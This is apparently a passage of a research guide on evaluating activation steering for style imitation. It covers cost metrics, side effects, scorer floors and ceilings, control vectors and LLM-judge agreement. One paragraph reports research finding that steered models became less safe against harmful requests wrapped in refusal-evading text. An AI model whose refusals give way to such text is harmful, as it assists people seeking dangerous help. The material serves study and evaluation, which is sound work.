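| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

A-PSR loses about a quarter of the scale for instruction relevance but hardly any fluency, a difference that is lost when its losses are averaged to 0.11. Plain subtraction raises the concept score by the same amount in every language, but its losses more than double outside English. An evaluator who tuned the steering strength on English prompts and then checked only the concept score would miss the larger losses in other languages.

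For most example-defined targets, the table is the safest choice. It needs one row for each strength tried, one for the unsteered model, and one for the translator's held-out pages. Without the last two, readers can't tell whether a fluency score of 1.4 is a loss.

### Cost measures that also respond to style

Measures of coherence and content preservation are not always independent of the target. For example, researchers often score a translation by comparing it with a human reference, but if the reference is the target translator's own version, the score goes up for matching that translator's wording as well as for getting the meaning right.

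The first translator of *Pinocchio* has "The salt water must have done it", and the second has "It must have been the effect of sea-water". Suppose the unsteered model writes "It must have been the salt water" and the steered model writes "The sea water must have done it". The two outputs mean the same thing. Their ROUGE-L word overlap with each reference, counting "sea-water" as two words, is as follows.

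| Output | First translator as reference | Second translator as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Steered toward the first translator | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Steering seems to double the quality of the translation when the first translator is the reference, and to halve it when the second is. Using both references nearly removes this dependence on the reference here. Scores that compare meaning instead of words should be less affected, but they may still be affected somewhat. A safer check is to have a bilingual reader, or a model that rates translations without a reference, compare the output directly with the Italian. Comparing the steered output with the unsteered one can count any change of style as lost content.

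A faithful imitation can also lose content because the translator did. If the first translator tends to cut difficult sentences, a model that has learned to imitate this will cut them too and score lower on a check against the Italian. The translator's own held-out pages should go through the same check. If they keep 85% of the original's details and the steered pages keep 84%, the steering has lost almost nothing beyond what the translator's style leaves out. The publisher may still not want the cuts, but that is an objection to the choice of target.

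Fluency ratings have the same difficulty with authors who write in fragments or repeat themselves. AxBench prompts its fluency judge to note grammatical errors and repetitive structures. If an author's fragments earn a 1 for fluency, a perfect imitation with full marks for the target and the content scores 1.5 overall. An imitation that replaces the fragments with ordinary sentences might get 1 for the target and 2 for both fluency and content, which also gives 1.5. If the judge gives the fragments a 0, the perfect imitation scores 0 overall.

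Rating the held-out exemplars too solves most of this, as it does with human raters. It can also show that an imitation is too fluent. If the author's pages average 1.0 for fluency and the steered pages average 1.8, the model is probably still writing in its own manner. The fluency score is best reported as a signed difference from the author's score.

### Behaviour that steering should leave alone

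Coherence and content preservation concern the requested output, but steering can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of such changes specificity and divide it into three parts. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity means that it still keeps that related behaviour when the prompts change.

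Goyal and Daumé tested steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The steered models mostly kept their general abilities and mostly still refused harmful requests. But when the harmful requests came with text designed to get around refusals, the steered models were less safe than the unsteered ones, with all five steering methods on all four models. The researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals. These methods would have passed a check of fluency and general knowledge. Goyal and Daumé also point out that AxBench rewards a model for bringing up the concept where it doesn't belong, so the benchmark has no clear definition of an unwanted effect.

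For the first translator's style, an evaluator could run these checks:

- General: the model answers factual questions and does arithmetic with the steering on.
- Control: the model translates a business letter, or a passage full of names, dates and sums of money, which should come through unchanged.
- Robust: the model does the same with a different source language or with dialect in the original.

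The first check matters less if the publisher steers the model only when it is translating novels. The other two matter for any novel that includes a letter or a bill.

Steering's side effects can also be improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on measures unrelated to the target, and that reversing the steering vector removed these gains or turned them into losses. They take this as a sign that the vector carries concepts besides the intended one. An evaluator who counts only losses would miss these gains.

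When only examples define the target, the evaluator also has to decide which changes belong to it, without a description to consult. The held-out exemplars can help. For each easily measured trait, the evaluator compares the unsteered outputs, the steered outputs and the translator's own pages on the same passages.

| Trait | Unsteered | Steered | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in words | 18 | 13 | 12 |
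| Sentences that are questions | 5% | 20% | 5% |

In this invented example, the shorter sentences are part of the imitation because their length is closer to the translator's. The extra questions are a side effect, because the translator asks no more questions than the unsteered model does. They may come from the steering exemplars, if those included an interrogation scene.

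## Checking the scorer before trusting its verdict

Comparing steered pages with the translator's own pages can separate imitation from side effects only if the scorer can recognise the translator. To test this before scoring any steered output, an evaluator can give the scorer texts already known to be the translator's or someone else's and check that it ranks them correctly.

### Texts with a known answer

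For the first translator of *Pinocchio*, a small test set could look like this.

| Test text | Score it should get | What a wrong score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pages by the first translator | High | The scorer can't recognise the target |
| Unsteered translations | Low | It accepts the model's ordinary prose |
| The second translator's version of the same pages | Low | It responds to human writing, or to the story |
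| Held-out pages with the words scrambled | Low | It counts words and ignores their order |
| A parody | Low | It responds to a few surface cues |

The first two rows give the ends of the scale. The ceiling is the average score of the held-out exemplars, which is about what a faithful imitation should score. The floor is the average score of the unsteered outputs.

To make the parody, the evaluator adds the translator's most obvious habits to unsteered translations, such as a favourite idiom on every page and semicolons wherever they fit. A scorer that passes these pages would also pass a steered model that had picked up only those habits. Parodies may be most likely to fool the scorer when an author's style varies little. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) suggests that authorship verifiers are easier to fool when an author writes consistently across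 documents, whether or not the style is distinctive.

A single scorer doesn't have to reject every bad text. A style embedding may reasonably give a scrambled page a high score, because the words are still the translator's. Another scorer, such as a coherence check, then has to reject it.

Han and Kim tested each of their five language-model judges on 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. One criterion passes a response only if it asks the user no follow-up questions, yet two judges passed a response made up entirely of questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the passing verdict after generating an explanation that the questions broke the rule. Han and Kim used a higher reasoning setting for the other judge, GPT-6 Luna. For Haiku, they loosened the pass rule to allow one tie, and they acknowledge doing so after seeing the result.

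DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, first look for simpler faults: missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that give every text the same score. When they compared two models that coach dental hygiene students, one appeared to be ahead partly because the other's answers had been cut off.

### Where a score lies between floor and ceiling

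With both ends measured, the evaluator can convert a raw score into a position, using the same rescaling as for fidelity scores:

position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If unsteered text scores 0.10, held-out exemplars score 0.85 and steered text scores 0.30, steering has covered 0.20/0.75, or 27%, of the distance from unsteered text to the exemplars. The raw 0.30 could look strong because it is triple the unsteered score, or weak because it is far below 1.

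Scores for unsteered text matter as much as scores for steered text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steering raised readers' ratings for joy by 1.26 points out of 7, from 2.57 for the unsteered texts to 3.83 for the most strongly steered ones. It raised their ratings for sadness by 2.19 points, from 1.35 to 3.54. Sadness therefore increased more, even though the steered texts scored slightly higher for joy.

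Error in either end makes a position less precise. Suppose the ceiling of 0.85 comes from ten held-out pages whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The true ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, which would put the position between 23% and 32%, even without any error in the other two scores.

The 27% figure also depends on the scale, so it doesn't mean that the output has 27% of the style. If the three scores are probabilities, converting them to log-odds first changes the result to 34%. Positions are useful for comparing methods under one scorer, and for roughly comparing scorers.

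### A scorer that puts the imitation above the author

Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, measured both ends for several scorers at once. The target was each of 50 bloggers in turn. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote posts from neutral summaries of the blogger's real ones, using four methods:

- It received no information about the blogger.
- It received five of the blogger's posts.
- It received a style profile that it had written from up to ten posts.
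- It received the blogger's posts along with posts by other people to avoid imitating.

These are all prompting methods, but the scorers would work the same way on steered text. LUAR is the authorship embedding that Tran and colleagues also used. A second language model judged outputs in two ways. It wrote five yes-or-no questions about each blogger's style and counted how many an output satisfied, and it separately decided whether the output and a real post could be by the same person. The last scorer compared the frequencies of 60 common words, such as "the". The table combines results from *PersonalBench* and a shorter paper on the same data, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026).

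| Scorer | Other bloggers' posts | The blogger's own posts | Model with no information | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR similarity | 0.626 | 0.756 | 0.484 | 0.508 |
| Style questions satisfied | 0.390 | 0.427 | 0.384 | 0.542 |
| Judged to be the same author | 7% | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| Common-word similarity | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.761 |

The style questions fail the check. They barely separate the blogger's own posts from other people's, and they score the best imitation, which came from the style profile, far above the blogger's own posts. Sawant points out that writing a style profile is nearly the same task as writing style questions, so the imitation was in effect tailored to the judge's test. The questions were also unstable. When the judge wrote them again for the same blogger, two lists of five shared only about two questions.

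The same-author verdict separates the bloggers, but it identifies the right one less than a third of the time. It also accepts 22% of the posts by the model that knew nothing about the blogger, probably because those posts, unlike other bloggers' posts, share a subject with the real post. On common words, the uninformed model already scores as high as the blogger, which leaves no room for improvement.

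LUAR is the only one of the four with a usable range, and on LUAR the best method hardly moved the output. With the uninformed model as the floor, the method covered 9% of the distance to the blogger. With other bloggers' posts as the floor, it scored below the floor, so its imitations are less like the blogger than a random person's posts are. The first floor shows how far the method moved the output, and the second compares the output with someone else's real writing. An evaluator should report both, and the second translator's pages make this possible for *Pinocchio*.

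LUAR was trained on human posts, so it might give all machine text lower scores. Sawant argues against this because LUAR's scores can identify which blogger a generated post was imitating, with an AUC of 0.918 when generated posts are compared with each other. But an equal penalty on all machine text wouldn't change that result, and it would still push every imitation below the floor. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from machine traces that readers of the blog wouldn't notice.

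The number of posts behind each score is one of two design details that could have reversed the conclusions. LUAR scores rise when it combines several posts, so the floor, which is the score for other bloggers' posts, is 0.398 with one post and 0.626 with five. Comparing five-post imitations (0.508) with the one-post floor would have wrongly suggested that the imitations beat it.

The prompt can also raise the uninformed model's baseline score. When the prompt contained the first sentence of the blogger's real post instead of a neutral summary, that model's same-author rate rose from 22% to 50%, because the sentence revealed the blogger's style. Showing the model five sample posts raised the share of style questions satisfied by 0.049 when the prompts used summaries, but appeared to lower it by 0.080 when they used first sentences. Letting a translation model see the translator's preceding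 page would raise the baseline in the same way.

### Control vectors

Even a scorer that passes all these checks can give steered text a higher score for a change that any disturbance would cause. For example, a closed-set classifier may rate text as closer to the target only because the text has become harder to recognise as the model's. Steering with control vectors measures how much of the gain is unrelated to the target.

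The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. If the steering vector is v = (3, −1), for example, (1, 3) has the same length, √10, but a different direction. The evaluator adds the random vector at the same layer and strength as v and scores the outputs. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which tests whether models can report being steered, used 50 random vectors per model to check for false alarms.

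One random vector isn't enough as a control, because it may be unusually harmless or harmful. A steering vector no better than random would still beat five random vectors one time in six, and 19 of them one time in 20. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five and subtracted their effect from the steering vector's. The steering vector's average advantage was 4.94 in standardised units and varied little with the choice of random vector (4.84 to 5.06). But the advantage was 0.00 with reversed answers, so beating the controls in one test format didn't guarantee beating them in another.

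Random vectors are also a fairly weak control. Texts differ mostly along a limited number of directions in activation space, while a random vector spreads its length over all directions. A vector from shuffled labels is a better control. The evaluator pools the exemplars and contrast texts, splits them randomly into two groups, subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's, and rescales the result to the length of v. This vector comes from the same texts and method as v, but the groups no longer correspond to "target" and "not the target".

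Each group should get the same number of exemplars. If one group of 20 gets 12 and the other gets 8, a fifth of the real difference remains (12/20 − 8/20). With ten in each, it cancels. For *Pinocchio*, where each paragraph appears in both sets, the evaluator can swap the labels on ten randomly chosen paragraphs, so that the story's content cancels too.

Most published examples of shuffling involve prompts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows a model translation pairs with the answers reassigned, so that "dog" comes with the Spanish for "cat". This keeps the prompt's content but breaks the task, and the paper can then test whether steering restores the task.

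The strictest control is a vector for a different exemplar set, such as the second translator's pages. The table continues the earlier worked example with invented scores for the controls, all from a scorer for the first translator.

| Output | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.10 | 0% |
| Random vector | 0.12 | 3% |
| Shuffled-label vector | 0.17 | 9% |
| Second translator's vector | 0.24 | 19% |
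| First translator's vector | 0.30 | 27% |
| Held-out pages by the first translator | 0.85 | 100% |

Steering with the wrong translator's vector also produces most of the 27%, so only about 8 points are specific to the first translator. This estimate is conservative because two translators of the same book may share some habits.

### When scorers disagree

Scorers often differ in strictness, but this matters little. In the fishing and islands study, Xenos and colleagues had people and a language-model judge score the same 296 responses. The judge was stricter about fluency, but both ranked the five methods in the same order. Measuring each scorer's floor and ceiling removes much of this difference.

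Differences in ranking or direction are more informative. The table lists common patterns, assuming each scorer gives consistent results when run twice on the same texts.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier high, readers low | Damaged text, or cues that readers ignore | Scores of scrambled exemplars |
| Similarity model high, readers low | Copying, or a shared subject | Overlap with the exemplars |
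| Judge high, the rest low | The method and the judge use the same list of traits | Whether the author's own pages score lower |
| Readers high, classifier or similarity model low | Machine traces that readers miss, or readers rewarding good prose | The question that readers answered |
| Single-text scorers high, set comparison poor | Outputs too much alike | Coverage |
| All low | Weak steering | Each scorer's ceiling |

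In the emotion study, readers' anger ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10 out of 7 as steering toward anger grew stronger. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to above 0.5. The classifier was 66% accurate on six emotions in its own tests, so it probably misclassified anger as disgust. Relying on it alone would have made the anger vector look like a failure. For surprise, readers' ratings and the classifier's scores both barely changed, which suggests that the steering itself failed.

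Random error can also look like disagreement. In Sawant's data, the correlations among LUAR, the style questions and common words were all below 0.07, and Sawant concludes that they measure different things. But a score from five yes-or-no questions and a score from one short post are both noisy, and noise lowers correlations even between scorers that measure the same thing. (The conflicting results that Wang, Tripto and colleagues got from four authorship measures are harder to explain this way, because they are averages over thousands of texts.)

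No published study appears to have run a trained classifier, a similarity model, a language-model judge, human readers and a comparison of whole sets on the same steered outputs. For a target given only by examples, Tran and colleagues come closest, using three style embeddings, a GPT-4.1 judge and human readers. On Reddit posts, the judge preferred steering to TinyStyler in 71.2% of decided cases and the human readers did in 61.6%, but two of the three embeddings favoured TinyStyler. The judge scored the full test set and the readers only 70 short items, so part of the 10-point gap between them may come from the difference in texts.

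On long texts the judge preferred steering to TinyStyler 93.9% of the time, while the two methods' StyleCAV embedding scores were nearly equal (0.715 and 0.714). TinyStyler's outputs were only a third as long as the originals, so the judge may have been rejecting cut-off texts rather than judging style. Scores for the target authors' own held-out posts and for a random vector would have made these results easier to interpret.

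### Judges that agree with each other

Agreement between language-model judges doesn't show that they are right, because judges trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. *MetaSteer* (2026) had three judges score the same steered outputs and took their strong agreement (a Krippendorff's α of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) as support for using such judges. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) likewise treats a correlation of 0.773 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reason to use GPT-4o in place of people. Both papers also compared judges with people, which is the evidence needed to trust a judge's scores.

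Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in June in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, with 42 judges on answers in eight Indian languages. The most useful part covers 1,182 answers to everyday questions, which three people and five judges all scored. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters. The last column is the square root of the product of the first two figures, which is what the judge–person correlation would be if judges and people responded to the same quality and differed only by independent errors.

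| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Expected if they measured the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high. On task quality, which has checkable requirements, it was 88% as high.

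Judges and people need to be compared with the same target. Judges' task-quality scores correlate at 0.418 with one person's ratings and at 0.519 with the average of three people's, which is a steadier target. Two people's ratings correlate at 0.474, so using the average only for the judges would make them look better than people. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold one person out and compare that person and each judge with the average of the other two.

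They also tested whether adding judges helps. They report angles between sets of scores, which convert into correlations. For acceptable language, the correlation with the two people is about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five judges, and 0.43 for the held-out person. They extrapolate that no number of judges would raise it above about 0.40. For hallucinations, the limit is 0.43, against 0.44 for the person. Both limits are only slightly below the held-out person's correlation, but the comparison is between a whole panel of judges and one person.

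The problem varied by language, from a large gap in Bengali to almost none in Telugu, and only one criterion was checkable. None of the texts came from steering. Still, judging whether a page sounds like the first translator is more like the tasks in the first two rows than the one in the third. By contrast, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used targets that anyone can check, such as whether a response contains emoji. GPT-5-nano's labels agreed with human annotation on 600 steered outputs with a kappa of 0.83.

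In Han and Kim's October study, rewording the instructions brought judges closer to each other but not to experts, which shows that agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and collected 129,770 judgments from five judges made by three companies. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges (α) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left it at 0.572, so the gain came from targeting the disputed ones. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts improved enough to meet the study's criteria.

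Han and Kim argue that an unclear instruction has several possible readings, and an editing model can't know which one the human raters used, so its edits can lead all the judges to the wrong one. They caution that they ran no equivalence test, so a small effect on agreement with experts remains possible. Also, the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models.

The same thing could happen to a judge that works from twenty paragraphs. If an evaluator rewords the prompt until several models agree, the new wording may have led them all to score for dialogue. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find the unclear point, and a few human labels to resolve it. Here, the evaluator can take the pages that split the judges to the publisher who supplied the examples and ask which ones sound right.
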